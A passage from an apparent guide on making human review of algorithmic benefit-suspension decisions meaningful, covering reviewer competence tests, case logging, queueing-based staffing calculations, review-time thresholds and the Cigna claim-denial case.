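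The Polish offices made only disagreement visible, and a form can have the same effect. Suppose that approving a suspension at the benefits agency takes one click, while changing it requires a written reason and a second form, which together take six minutes. A reviewer who changes five proposals in a day spends 30 minutes on the paperwork, enough time for two and a half careful reviews. If managers also rank reviewers by the number of cases they finish, the reviewer who changes the most proposals will appear to be the slowest.

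The agency can measure this imbalance by counting the steps and minutes that each outcome requires once the reviewer has decided. It should also compare how often supervisors query changes with how often they query approvals. Any compulsory step that applies only to changes counts as a failure.

The obvious remedy is to ask for a short reason whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the output. Under the Dutch draft, reviewers are already expected to be able to justify either decision. At 30 seconds each, reasons for 1,200 decisions would take ten hours of staff time a day. That time is worthwhile only if the reasons contain information, such as which document shows that the wages belong to this claimant. Selecting "I agree with the proposal" from a menu would not provide any.

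The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also says that an organisation should not punish reviewers for mistakes, but should still be able to assess the quality of their work. These aims can conflict. An organisation could reconcile them by offering training when a reviewer examines a file but judges it wrongly, and reserving discipline for reviewers who repeatedly approve files they never opened.

### Whether the reviewer could decide unaided

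The usual evidence that a reviewer is competent is attendance at a training course, which does not show what the reviewer learned. The questions in the Dutch draft are a better test. They cover whether reviewers know which data the algorithm uses, which inputs affect its result most, how often it is wrong, and when a particular output is likely to be wrong. In an Austrian case that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites, an administrative court ruled that the organisation must train and instruct reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

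Competence also includes knowledge of the subject. A benefits reviewer needs to know, for instance, that arrears may not count as income for the month in which they arrive. This knowledge can partly make up for not understanding the algorithm, since, as the draft notes, a reviewer without that understanding would in effect have to assess the whole case again. That is slow but still a genuine review, and a reviewer who knows the software but not the benefit rules couldn't do it.

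The most direct test is whether the reviewer can do the task without the machine. The Dutch authority asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, the EDPS recommends testing this periodically, and Ghanem adds scheduled practice without the algorithm because people lose skills they don't use.

At the agency, a tester could give each reviewer 40 past files with the score and the proposal removed, and ask whether the agency should suspend the payments. The record is the dated result and the version of the scoring system in use at the time. The EDPS points out that a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete, so the agency should also count it as a failure if a reviewer has not taken a test since the last major update.

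A reviewer who passes the test unaided may do worse with a score on the screen. Someone who gets 34 of 40 files right unaided may get only 27 right on comparable files that display a misleading score. For one reviewer, that gap could be due to chance, but the same gap across the whole team would suggest that reviewers are following the score even when they know enough to judge the file correctly.

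Some tasks require more expertise than one person has. The Dutch draft suggests a "team in the loop", in which people who know the subject work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. The agency should test the team and check the log to confirm that the reviewers consult these colleagues.

### Which documents the reviewer opened

The EU guidelines require reviewers to consider all the relevant data, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens takes to include facts that the algorithm never processed. For example, a misplaced comma may have made an ordinary amount look suspicious, an address field may be empty because the person has a protected address, or a warehouse worker may have clocked in late because of a dentist appointment. The authority says that the decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to consider such facts.

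For each type of case, the agency can list the documents a reviewer needs to detect a known kind of error. Suppose the summary screen shows only the wage amount, while the employee's name and the period of work appear in the wage record. A reviewer who doesn't open the wage record can't discover that the wages belong to someone else. The indicator is the share of approved suspensions for which the reviewer opened the wage record before approving, and the software can log this automatically.

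Reviewers also need a way to obtain facts that are not in the file. The agency can count how often reviewers ask a claimant or an employer for information and how often they decide before the reply is due. But a high number of requests isn't automatically a good sign. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that people may find such a request unpleasant and that further investigation can itself affect them significantly.

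Showing reviewers more data does not always help them. An algorithm may use hundreds or thousands of data points, more than any reviewer can take in. A risk score of 0.5 also means little to someone who doesn't know what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. The EDPS recommends explaining the system's logic or the decision under review in plain language, and hiding sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't need.

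The order in which reviewers see the data matters because people tend to hold on to the first thing they see. The Dutch draft cites research in which people were more likely to judge something a risk when the algorithm's output included a risk score. Respondents to the consultation, summarised in *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), added that people concentrate on the information in front of them and ignore what is missing. On this evidence, the EDPS's recommendation to display confidence scores, which estimate how likely the system's output is to be correct, needs some care. A reviewer who sees "96 per cent confident" before opening the file may not examine it closely, so the agency could display the score after the reviewer has recorded a first opinion.

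### Whether the decision takes effect

A reviewer has *authority* if they are permitted to change an outcome, and *influence* if their decision affects what happens to the claimant's money. If a reviewer rejects a suspension at three o'clock but a program had already stopped the payment at noon, the reviewer had no influence when the payment stopped. The same is true if the rejection never reaches the payment system. The agency can detect both faults by checking, for every case, whether the review came before the suspension and whether the payment outcome matched the reviewer's decision. It needs no statistics, because even one suspension that precedes its review is a failure.

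The score also influences the reviewer. To limit this, Ghanem requires reviewers to record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. The indicators are the proportion of decisions with such a record and the rate of disagreement between that judgement and the recommendation.

This is difficult at the benefits agency, where every file is in the queue because the system proposed a suspension, so hiding the score doesn't hide the proposal. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. If one file in ten came from an unflagged claimant, reviewers could no longer infer from a file's presence in the queue that the system had proposed a suspension. They might also notice overpayments that the system missed. The agency would be examining people it had no reason to suspect, so it should confine these reviews to documents it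 already holds and contact the claimant only if those documents reveal a problem.

### What to log for each case

Most of these indicators come from the same source, a log of what happened to each proposal. An end-of-day list of approvals and names is too thin. For each case, the agency should log:

- the version of the system, the data it used with their dates, the score, the threshold and the proposal;
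- the times at which the case entered the queue, the reviewer opened it, paused, resumed and decided, and the payment system acted;
- the reviewer's identity and permissions at that time;
- each document the reviewer opened, and whether this was before or after the score appeared;
- the reviewer's first judgement, if the process asks for one;
- requests for information, the replies, and any data the reviewer corrected;
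- the final decision and the reason for it, whether the reviewer approved or changed the proposal;
- any referral to a colleague, any query from a supervisor, and any later change to the reviewer's decision;
- what the payment system did, and the result of any objection by the claimant.

The software should automatically record events such as opening a document. If reviewers had to tick a box for each event, it would take up their time, and the log would show only what they ticked, which might not match what they did.

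Respondents to the Dutch consultation wanted reviewers to be able to record their disagreement with the algorithm, partly so that an outside supervisor could reconstruct the decision. The EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse all overrides, and the law firm DLA Piper adds that patterns of disagreement should lead to changes in training and in the model or its rules. This is sensible, but a log that describes only overrides in detail would repeat the Polish handbook's approach and miss the errors that reviewers approved.

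The EDPS's advice on auditing the log avoids this problem. The EDPS recommends examining a fixed share of cases, such as 10 per cent, that includes different outcomes. For the agency, that means 120 cases a day. At 12 minutes each, checking them properly would take four people's daily review time, so the agency may choose a smaller share, provided it still includes approvals.

The log can be used to monitor reviewers as well as the system. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm, and the effect depends largely on how the organisation conducts and explains it. The agency could give line managers figures for whole teams and let only a separate quality group see individual records. It should also tell reviewers that the group examines approvals as closely as changes.

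### The conditions for the benefits agency

The following table applies the method to the agency. The failing results were chosen for this invented case, and an organisation that makes other kinds of decisions would need different ones.

| Legal word | Condition | Indicator | Record | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Every reviewer can stop, change or postpone a suspension without permission | Reviewers on duty whose accounts do not allow this | Dated list of permissions | One such reviewer |
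| Authority | Disagreeing takes no more effort than agreeing | Steps and minutes needed to record each outcome | Timed walk-through of the screens | A compulsory step that applies only to changes |
| Authority | A reviewer can halt the system | Time from alarm to halt | Report of the exercise | Suspensions continue after the alarm |
| Competence | Every reviewer can decide without the score | Share of test files decided correctly unaided | Dated test result with system version | A result below the trial mark, or no test since the last major update |
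| Competence | Every reviewer can explain why the system flagged a case and when it may be wrong | Answers about flagged test files | Marked answers | The reviewer cannot name the data behind the score |
| Relevant data | The reviewer checks whose wages these are and for which period | Approved suspensions without a prior look at the wage record | Document events in the case log | One such suspension |
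| Relevant data | The reviewer obtains missing facts | Share of cases with a request to the claimant or employer | Requests and replies in the case log | A share below the limit from the trial |
| Influence | No suspension takes effect before the review | Payments stopped before the reviewer decided | Time stamps of decision and payment | One such payment |
| Influence | The payment system carries out the reviewer's decision | Cases in which the two differ | Decision and payment record | One uncorrected difference |
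| Influence | The reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the score | Decisions with an earlier judgement on record | Time stamps of judgement and score | The score appeared first |
| All four | The reviewer has enough time | Review time, cases per reviewer, queue depth | Case log and staff rota | A value outside the limits from the trial |

Failures in different rows have different legal consequences. If a reviewer approved one suspension without opening the wage record, that decision is in doubt. If no reviewer had permission to stop a suspension, every decision that day would be solely automated, regardless of the results in the other rows.

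### Why a good result proves less than a bad one

If the name appears only in the wage record, a reviewer who never opened that record cannot have checked the name. A log showing that the reviewer opened the record doesn't establish that they compared the name with the claimant's, since they may have looked only at the amount or not read the record at all.

The indicators can therefore establish that a proper review was impossible, but not that one took place. Suppose reviewers approved 1,150 suspensions in a day and opened the wage record for 400 of them. The agency knows that nobody checked whose wages were involved in the other 750 cases, but it knows only that someone could have checked in the 400.

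Once reviewers know what the agency counts, they can improve their figures without reviewing carefully, for example by opening each document for a second and closing it. A good figure is then even weaker evidence of careful review, but a bad figure still points to a problem. To find out whether reviews that look careful catch errors, the agency needs seeded cases, which contain known errors.

Figures that suggest poor review can also mislead, because the log may be incomplete. A reviewer may have read the record on paper or on a colleague's screen, or the software may have failed to register the event. Before anyone relies on the log, someone should sit beside a few reviewers for a day and compare what they do with what it records.

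### Setting a threshold from a trial

Some limits in the table need no trial because a single case is enough. Others, such as how often a reviewer should ask for more information, depend on the claimants and their files. A manager who picks a round number for these limits cannot defend it.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends that organisations test an algorithm with reviewers before using it. The test should show how much time the reviewers need, what knowledge they lack and which facts the algorithm leaves out. The authority suggests going through the process with them several times, with synthetic data if necessary, and recording the results in the data protection impact assessment. The agency can use the same test to set its other limits.

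An agency might draw 300 past proposals at random and give them to experienced reviewers with the complete file and no daily target. A second group checks the conclusions. Suppose the reviewers ask a claimant or an employer for more information in 45 cases, or 15 per cent. The true share for careful work then probably lies between 11 and 19 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). The agency sets its lower limit for this share at 11 per cent.

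In a normal week of 6,000 proposals, 11 per cent would mean 660 requests. If the log contains only 120, either reviewers are deciding hundreds of cases without facts that careful reviewers would have requested, or the cases have become much simpler since the trial. The agency can find out which by having the trial group examine a sample of that week's files.

Applying the same limit to one reviewer on a single day would be unfair. Someone who carefully examines 30 cases a day should make four or five requests on average, but will make one or none on about one day in twenty by chance. The agency should judge individuals over several weeks, and only if they receive a similar mix of cases.

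The conditions of the trial matter more than its size. If the agency observed its present staff at their usual pace, found that they made requests in 2 per cent of cases and adopted that as its limit, the limit would only reflect their existing habits. The trial has to show what reviewers do when they have the time and documents they need, even if the agency then finds that it can't work that way every day.

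A trial can also show that an indicator is useless. The agency could give some reviewers only the summary screen and others the full file, including the wage record. If both groups found the same number of errors, the agency would have no reason to track whether reviewers open the wage record.

The limits are valid only while the cases stay similar. The EDPS recommends re-examining the oversight procedure whenever an organisation updates the system. If a new version began to flag people with several employers, careful reviewers might need more information in 30 per cent of cases. Reviewers who asked for it in 12 per cent would still meet the old limit.

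## Matching reviewers to the caseload and limiting the queue

In the trial, experienced reviewers had the complete file and no daily target. On an ordinary day, 1,200 new proposals arrive regardless of how many reviewers are available, so the agency has to work out how many people it needs to review them all with the same care.

### How many reviewers the caseload needs

The *arrival rate* is the number of cases that enter the queue in a given period, here 1,200 a day. At 12 minutes each, they bring 14,400 minutes of work, and the reviewers on duty must have at least that much time between them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this condition as

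V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of cases in a period, L is the time one case needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Naito has patent offices, courts and scientific journals in mind, and calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about how much institutions can handle. For the agency it is plain arithmetic, provided that the 12 minutes are right.

Each reviewer has 360 minutes a day, so the agency needs at least 40 reviewers. *Occupancy* is the share of available review time that the cases take up. With 40 reviewers it is 100 per cent, so the queue grows if even one person is off sick. To keep occupancy at or below 85 per cent, the agency needs 48 reviewers on duty. If one in seven is away on a typical day because of leave, illness or training, it has to employ 56.

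Cases that come back also take time. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) modelled workplaces where people check AI output. They count later repair work as part of the time each case takes. If 5 per cent of the agency's cases return to the same reviewers and take another 40 minutes each, the average case takes 14 minutes instead of 12, and the agency needs 55 reviewers to stay within 85 per cent.

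The agency has to decide how long each review should take before it decides how many reviewers to employ, because otherwise it may employ too few for careful review. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models an online clinic where 50 patients arrive each hour and a doctor can either confirm an AI recommendation in five minutes or make an independent diagnosis in ten. Under the paper's cost assumptions, the clinic does best to employ five doctors and have them confirm recommendations. Five doctors can confirm 60 recommendations an hour but can diagnose only 30 patients independently. If they doubted the recommendations and all switched to independent diagnosis, the queue would grow by 20 patients an hour.

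### What happens with 30 reviewers

*Waiting time* runs from the moment a case enters the queue until a reviewer opens it. In a stable queue, waiting time and queue depth are tied together by Little's law:

average queue depth = arrival rate × average waiting time

The average number of cases in a queue is the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, so if 1,200 cases arrive each day and wait half a day on average, the queue averages 600 cases. John Little proved this formula in 1961, and his *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011) surveys its practical uses. It holds regardless of how irregularly cases arrive, how much review times vary, or what order reviewers take the cases in, as long as the queue is stable, meaning that in the long run as many cases leave it as enter it.

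The agency's 30 reviewers can review 900 cases a day at 12 minutes each, but the queue still grows by 300 a day and reaches 3,000 after ten working days. If reviewers take the oldest case first, a case that arrives then will wait about 3.3 days while they work through the 3,000 ahead of it. The agency has two days to review a case before the next payment goes out. New cases start to miss that deadline after the sixth day, when the queue passes 1,800.

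Managers will see a shorter wait in their reports than new cases face, because the reports average over completed cases, which arrived when the queue was shorter. The case that a reviewer opens at the end of the tenth day, for example, arrived two and a half days earlier. In a stable queue the two waits would be about the same, so if new cases can regularly expect to wait longer than the cases now being finished did, the agency is falling behind.

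Thirty reviewers can keep the queue level only by cutting each review from 12 minutes to nine. They then finish 1,200 cases a day, as 40 reviewers would at the proper pace, so the queue is the same length. The three minutes cut from each review may be the time a reviewer needs to open the wage record and check the name. Queue depth is therefore a poor measure of staffing unless the agency reads it together with review time.

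Reviews can get shorter without anyone ordering it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer weighs the benefit of checking one case against the delay this causes for all the others. The busier the queue, the riskier a case has to look before the reviewer checks it. In one of their calculations, checking declines as risky cases become more common, even though the number of arrivals stays the same. The reviewer at first passes cases unchecked if the apparent risk of an error is below about 11 per cent, then raises that limit to about 33 per cent.

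This is a mathematical result about a reviewer who wants to keep waits short, and it isn't based on observations of real staff. Still, a manager who praises people for a short queue gives them the same motive. At the extreme, reviewers rubber-stamp decisions, which *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) predicts will happen once decisions arrive much faster than people can verify them.

### Why waits rise steeply near full occupancy

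Employing 48 people for work that 40 could do leaves spare time, which is needed because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. A reviewer who has nothing to do for 20 minutes in the morning can't use that time in the afternoon, when four cases arrive at once. As occupancy nears 100%, gaps in which to catch up become rare, and one cluster of cases is still waiting when the next arrives.

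For a single reviewer whose cases arrive at random, the average wait is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S

Here ρ is occupancy as a fraction, S is the average review time, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. Suppose the standard deviation is also 12 minutes, so that c is 1 and the middle term drops out. A reviewer who can finish at most 30 cases a day and receives 24 has an occupancy of 0.8, and cases wait 48 minutes on average. With 27 cases a day they wait 108 minutes. With 29 they wait 348 minutes, which is almost a full day of review time and about seven times the wait with 24.

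The middle term matters when cases differ a lot. If nine in ten reviews took six minutes and the tenth took 66, the average would still be 12 minutes, but cases would wait more than three times as long as if every review took exactly 12. An agency that plans with the average review time alone will miss this difference.

A large team that shares one queue copes much better, because whoever is free takes the next case. For teams of 6, 10 and 15, Xiao calculated that the chance of having to wait stays modest up to about 80 per cent occupancy and rises sharply as the team approaches its limit. By the same formula, about one case in six has to wait if the agency has 48 reviewers. With 41, about four in five wait, but the average wait is still only ten minutes.

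So if cases arrived independently of each other at a steady rate, the agency could manage with far fewer than 48. The better argument for a reserve is that they don't. One batch of outdated wage records might add 600 proposals in a single morning, and the time needed to work them off depends entirely on the spare capacity:

| Reviewers on duty | Occupancy on a normal day | Spare reviews a day | Working days to clear 600 extra cases |
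|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0 | The queue never clears |
| 41 | 98% | 30 | 20 |
| 44 | 91% | 120 | 5 |
| 48 | 83% | 240 | 2.5 |

Absences have a similar effect. With 48 reviewers on the rota, eight can be away before the queue starts to grow from day to day, compared with only one if the rota has 41.

The 85 per cent figure is a choice and would not suit every office. Xiao cites the square-root staffing principle, which goes back to work by Halfin and Whitt in 1981. In its usual form, the reserve should grow with the square root of the workload. An office with enough cases for four reviewers would add about two, which puts occupancy at 67 per cent. The agency would add about six to its 40. A very large centre could run safely at over 90 per cent if its cases arrived independently. But faulty wage records would produce many cases at once there too, so the centre should not rely on the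 formula alone.

### Why an average workload is a poor guide

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies how to divide payments between software and human analysts. In Deng's method, the software may approve or block a payment by itself only if recent random checks provide enough evidence that it rarely gets such payments wrong. Analysts handle all other payments and carry out the checks.

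Two operations with almost equal average review loads can need very different numbers of reviewers. In a dataset of European card payments, analysts had to review 46 per cent of payments on average. The median was about 35 per cent, but the 95th percentile was 100 per cent, so in at least one hour in twenty every payment went to the analysts. A bank with enough staff to review half of all payments would have been overwhelmed in about 41 per cent of the hours. In a dataset of cryptocurrency transactions, the average was 43 per cent but the 95th percentile was only 55 per cent, and the same staff would have been too few in about 11 per cent of the periods.

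The bad hours were also consecutive. In the card data, the software did not have enough evidence to approve its first payment until about the seventh of the 24 hours, on average, and analysts had to review everything before then. An organisation that starts a new system, or withdraws an existing system's permission to act alone, should expect a similar rush of reviews.

Deng simulated the checks on public datasets and counted reviews, but did not model how long each review takes, when analysts work, or how queues build up. The percentages therefore show how much work would arrive, but not how long it would wait. The wait depends on the order of busy and quiet periods, which percentiles don't capture.

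Suppose the agency receives 900 proposals on 16 days of a month and 2,400 on the other four. The average is still 1,200 a day. With 48 reviewers, who can handle 1,440 cases a day, a busy day leaves 960 cases unreviewed. If the busy days are a week apart, the reviewers clear these within two days and no case waits longer than a day. If all four are consecutive, the queue reaches 3,840, new cases wait about 2.7 days, and clearing the queue takes more than seven quiet days. The agency should therefore test its planned number of reviewers against the past year's daily arrivals, in their original order.

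Past arrivals are of limited use for planning staffing if the caseload is changing. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, according to Naito, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Caseloads can also grow over several years. New York's financial regulator, NYDFS (2025), found serious weaknesses in the anti-money-laundering controls at Block, the company behind the payment app Cash App. Block's backlog of alerts about suspicious activity had grown from 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020. In a passage of the order quoted by BankersOnline, a website for bank employees, the regulator attributed this partly to Block's failure to predict how customer growth would affect alert volume and staffing.

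Even slow growth uses up a reserve quickly. If the agency's caseload grew by 2 per cent a month, its 48 reviewers would reach full occupancy within ten months.

### Who pays when too many cases arrive

The agency can calculate in advance the longest queue it can tolerate. Its 48 reviewers handle 1,440 cases a day and each case must be reviewed within two days, so the limit is 2,880 cases. It should also track the age of the oldest case, since reviewers who put off difficult files can keep the total low while a few claimants wait for weeks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. Above that load, the organisation must add reviewers, slow the system down or pause its less important work.

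Adding reviewers preserves both the depth of review and the number of cases, but it costs the agency, and ultimately the taxpayer, money. The agency also can't hire and train them in the week when the queue overflows. It needs people who already know the work and can step in from other teams, whose own queues will then grow. Hiring won't solve the problem permanently if the caseload keeps rising. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the capacity is enough for only 2.6 years.

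The agency can also have the system propose fewer suspensions, because it sets the threshold itself, whereas a patent office can't choose how many people apply. If the agency has 30 reviewers and wants to stay at 85 per cent occupancy, it can review 765 proposals a day and should raise the threshold until it gets no more than that. It will then miss some overpayments, mostly at public expense, though a few claimants may also run up a larger debt before anyone notices the mistake.

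A dated change to the threshold that applies to everyone is easier to defend than adjustments from hour to hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies systems that hand cases over to human experts, sets the penalty for each handover according to how busy the experts are at the time. That makes sense for keeping waits short, but in a benefits agency it would mean treating two claimants with identical records differently because the system scored one of them on a busy Monday.

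Delaying the suspensions protects claimants as long as their payments continue in the meantime. The agency pays for the delay, and may later ask claimants to return money they were not due. Delay works well for a temporary surge but not for a permanent shortage of reviewers, because with 30 reviewers the wait for a new case grows by a third of a day every day. It also works badly for first-time applicants, who have no payments to continue and go without the benefit while they wait, unless the agency makes provisional payments.

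The agency spends least if it lets some suspensions take effect without review, but this harms claimants. If 300 suspensions a day go through unread and one in ten is wrong, 30 people a day lose their income because of an error that nobody had the chance to notice. This can happen without anyone deciding on it as a policy, if the software approves any proposal that has been waiting for two days. Someone may have chosen that setting years ago to keep the queue tidy. Anyone who inspects a review process should ask what happens to cases that aren't reviewed in time.

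If the agency chooses the 900 reviewed cases at random and reviewers find 90 errors, it can estimate that the other 300 contain about 30, but it doesn't know which decisions are wrong. As with spot checks, the decisions that nobody read are still solely automated, because no person influenced them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions. Stopping someone's income doesn't qualify, since paying the money back later may not undo the harm.

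With 48 reviewers on duty, the agency might adopt the following rules before it needs them:

- When 1,440 cases are waiting, a full day's work, trained colleagues from other teams join the reviewers.
- At 2,160 cases, the system stops proposing suspensions in the lowest band of scores above the threshold.
- At 2,880 cases, it makes no new proposals at all until the queue is back below 1,440.
- At every stage, payments continue until a reviewer has decided, and reviewers keep the full time for each case.

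If only 30 reviewers are on duty, the three limits fall to 900, 1,350 and 1,800. Naito argues that a fixed cap on reviewers' time replaces a hidden decline in quality with an open decision about who has to wait, which people can audit and contest. At the agency, someone would have to sign an order to pause the system, which would leave a record, whereas reviewers can speed up without anyone signing anything.

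### How a queue figure can mislead

Managers who are held responsible for the length of the queue may find ways to shorten it without reviewing cases. Each of these has a detectable effect on some other figure.

The crudest way to shorten the queue is to close cases in bulk. Late on Friday someone selects 600 waiting proposals and approves them together, and the weekly report shows a much shorter queue. The number of decisions per reviewer per hour reveals this, since a careful reviewer finishes five. A bulk decision can also be proper, for example if the agency discovers a faulty batch of wage records and cancels every suspension based on it. The log should therefore show whether someone approved or cancelled the proposals, and why.

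Relabelling cases can also hide delays. A reviewer may mark a file "awaiting information" because a payslip is missing, but if the dashboard doesn't count such files, the reviewer can also use the label to set difficult cases aside. Closing a case and reopening it as a new one hides delays too, because it resets the case's age. The agency can detect both practices by measuring the total time from the system's proposal to the final decision, without pausing the clock or restarting it when the claimant gets a new case number.

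Some cases may never enter the queue. If the software releases proposals only when a reviewer is free, the queue will always be short while unreleased cases build up in the scoring system. An agency can detect this by checking that the cases waiting in the morning, plus the day's new proposals, minus the day's decisions, equal the cases waiting in the evening. If the agency starts with 500 cases, the system makes 1,200 proposals and reviewers decide 1,100, there should be 600 left. If the dashboard shows 200, then 400 are missing from the queue. The number of new proposals has to come from the scoring system, because the queue software can't count proposals it hasn't received.

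An outside inspector can use Little's law to make a similar check over longer periods with three numbers. Suppose the agency reports a stable queue averaging 300 cases and 1,200 new proposals a day, while a sample of files shows an average of two days between proposal and decision. Then about 2,400 cases must have been open on average, and the official figure leaves out about 2,100 of them. The few minutes spent reviewing each case are too short to explain the difference.

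Work that leaves the queue and comes back elsewhere is the hardest to spot. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that a process looks artificially cheap if its errors fall on customers, on other departments or in a later reporting period. At the agency, a hasty approval shortens the queue today but leads to an objection two months later, which a different team has to handle. To count this work, the agency has to follow cases after it closes them and add the later work to the original review time. Cutting three minutes from each of 1,200 daily reviews saves 3,600 minutes, but 60 extra objections a day, at an hour each, would cancel that saving.

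## Setting and measuring the time for each review

Every staffing figure for the benefits agency is based on a careful review taking 12 minutes. If it took 18, the agency would need at least 60 reviewers on duty instead of 40. A manager who wants to employ fewer people can lower the calculated number of reviewers by assuming a shorter review time. The agency therefore has to derive the time from the work itself, and then check whether reviewers spend that long.

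### Deriving the time from the work

The agency needs two figures. The *planning time* is the average length of a careful review and determines how many reviewers to employ. The *minimum review time* is the shortest time in which a competent person can complete every required step. A review shorter than the planning time may be good, but one shorter than the minimum must have skipped a required step.

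The agency finds both figures by listing the steps for one type of case and timing experienced staff on past files. The staff should not see the score or the proposed outcome. Someone who knows the proposed outcome can stop reading as soon as the file seems to support it, and the recorded time would then show only how long it takes to agree. The agency should count only reviews that reached the right outcome for the right reason, since a lucky guess can be very quick.

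For claimants with one employer and one wage record, the trial might produce these times:

| Step | Average time | Fastest correct time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claim and the declared income | 1.5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Check whose wage record it is and which period it covers | 2 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Compare the amounts and apply the benefit rules | 2 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Consider the claimant's circumstances and earlier letters | 2 minutes | 45 seconds |
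| Decide and record the reason | 1.5 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Total | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |

The three-minute minimum adds up the fastest time for each step, even if five different people achieved them. Hardly anyone will be the fastest at every step, so the minimum is probably shorter than any complete review in the trial. Because the minimum is so lenient, a reviewer who finishes in one minute can't plausibly claim to be just a little quicker than average.

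Other types of case need their own limits. The EDPS illustrates this with a photograph of a driver. Confirming that the picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. The agency might divide its caseload as follows:

| Type of case | Share of cases | Planning time | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 60% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Several employers | 30% | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
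| Arrears or irregular income | 10% | 21 minutes | 7 minutes |

With these shares, the average is 12 minutes. If the agency applied the three-minute limit to every case, it would pass a hurried review of several wage records. If it applied the seven-minute limit, it would flag many sound reviews of simple cases. The software should assign the case type from facts such as the number of employers, because a reviewer who had rushed a difficult case could otherwise label it simple.

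The minimum time makes sense only for approvals. To approve a suspension, a reviewer has to rule out every known kind of error, but a single decisive fact is enough to reject it. For example, a reviewer who sees another person's name on the wage record can correctly reject the proposal within a minute.

### Measuring active time from a log

Software records events, such as opening a document, scrolling or pressing a button. It can't record what the reviewer does between them, so any figure for active time involves some guesswork.

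Suppose a reviewer opens a file at 11:50, scrolls at 11:51, opens the wage record at 11:53 and goes to lunch. The next event is at 12:40, and the reviewer approves the suspension at 12:41. The file was on the screen for 51 minutes, but if the agency counts at most three minutes of any gap between events, the review time is seven minutes. The three-minute cap is a compromise, because a 30-second cap would treat someone reading a long letter as idle and a 15-minute cap would count coffee breaks as review time. The trial can also help set the cap by showing how long careful reviewers look at the longest document without touching the mouse.

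Review times can also be overstated when reviewers keep several files open. If a clock runs for each file, ten files open for an hour are recorded as ten hours of work. The clock should run only for the file in the front window. As a check, one person's review times for a day must not add up to more than their hours on duty.

Batch approval can make recorded review times too long or too short. If a reviewer selects 50 proposals and approves them all a minute later, some software will record one minute for each, although the reviewer spent an average of 1.2 seconds per case. Another reviewer might spend a morning reading 20 files carefully, then take a minute to approve them together. A log that times only the approval screen would record three seconds per file. To avoid both errors, the agency should add up all the time the reviewer spent in each file before the decision, including on earlier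 days, and count the time on the approval screen once for the whole batch.

### Why the average hides the fastest cases

In one day, an agency's reviewers close 240 of 1,200 cases in under a minute. The median review time of nine minutes and the mean of 12 on the agency's dashboard still look reassuring.

The median is the time of the case in the middle, so it doesn't show how short the shorter reviews were. It would still be nine minutes if 599 of the reviews had taken one second each. The mean includes the short reviews, but long ones can offset them. If the 240 fast cases took 30 seconds each and the other 960 averaged just under 15 minutes, the mean would be 12 minutes. Some of those long reviews might include time when the screen was idle.

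A better measure is the share of approvals that took less than the minimum time for their type. The agency should check who made these approvals and when. If four reviewers each spent under a minute on each of 60 approvals, the agency needs to speak to those four. If all 48 reviewers on duty rushed five cases each, the process is more likely to be the cause. For example, reviewers may be hurrying to meet a target at the end of the day, or they may all have come to trust a certain range of high scores.

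The good median doesn't help the 240 claimants, because the legal test of meaningful involvement applies to each decision separately.

### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute about review time concerns Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum. It reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which comes to about 100 hours in total.

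Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks whether the company accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the diagnosis given. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said these doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said.

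This speed also affected which claims Cigna refused. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that the change would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 for each refused claim, less than an ordinary refusal would have cost to process. Cigna would have had little financial reason to refuse these claims if its doctors had needed to read the files.

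Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of the refusals, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

ProPublica took the figure of 1.2 seconds from internal company documents, which it later described as spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. It did not publish the calculation, so it is unclear whether Cigna's software timed each claim or someone divided the length of a session by the number of claims in it. Batch approval could have distorted the result.

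The exact average is open to doubt, but a company scorecard in the same records allows a rough check. It lists one medical director as having refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had spent 40 full eight-hour days on nothing else, that would leave less than ten seconds per claim.

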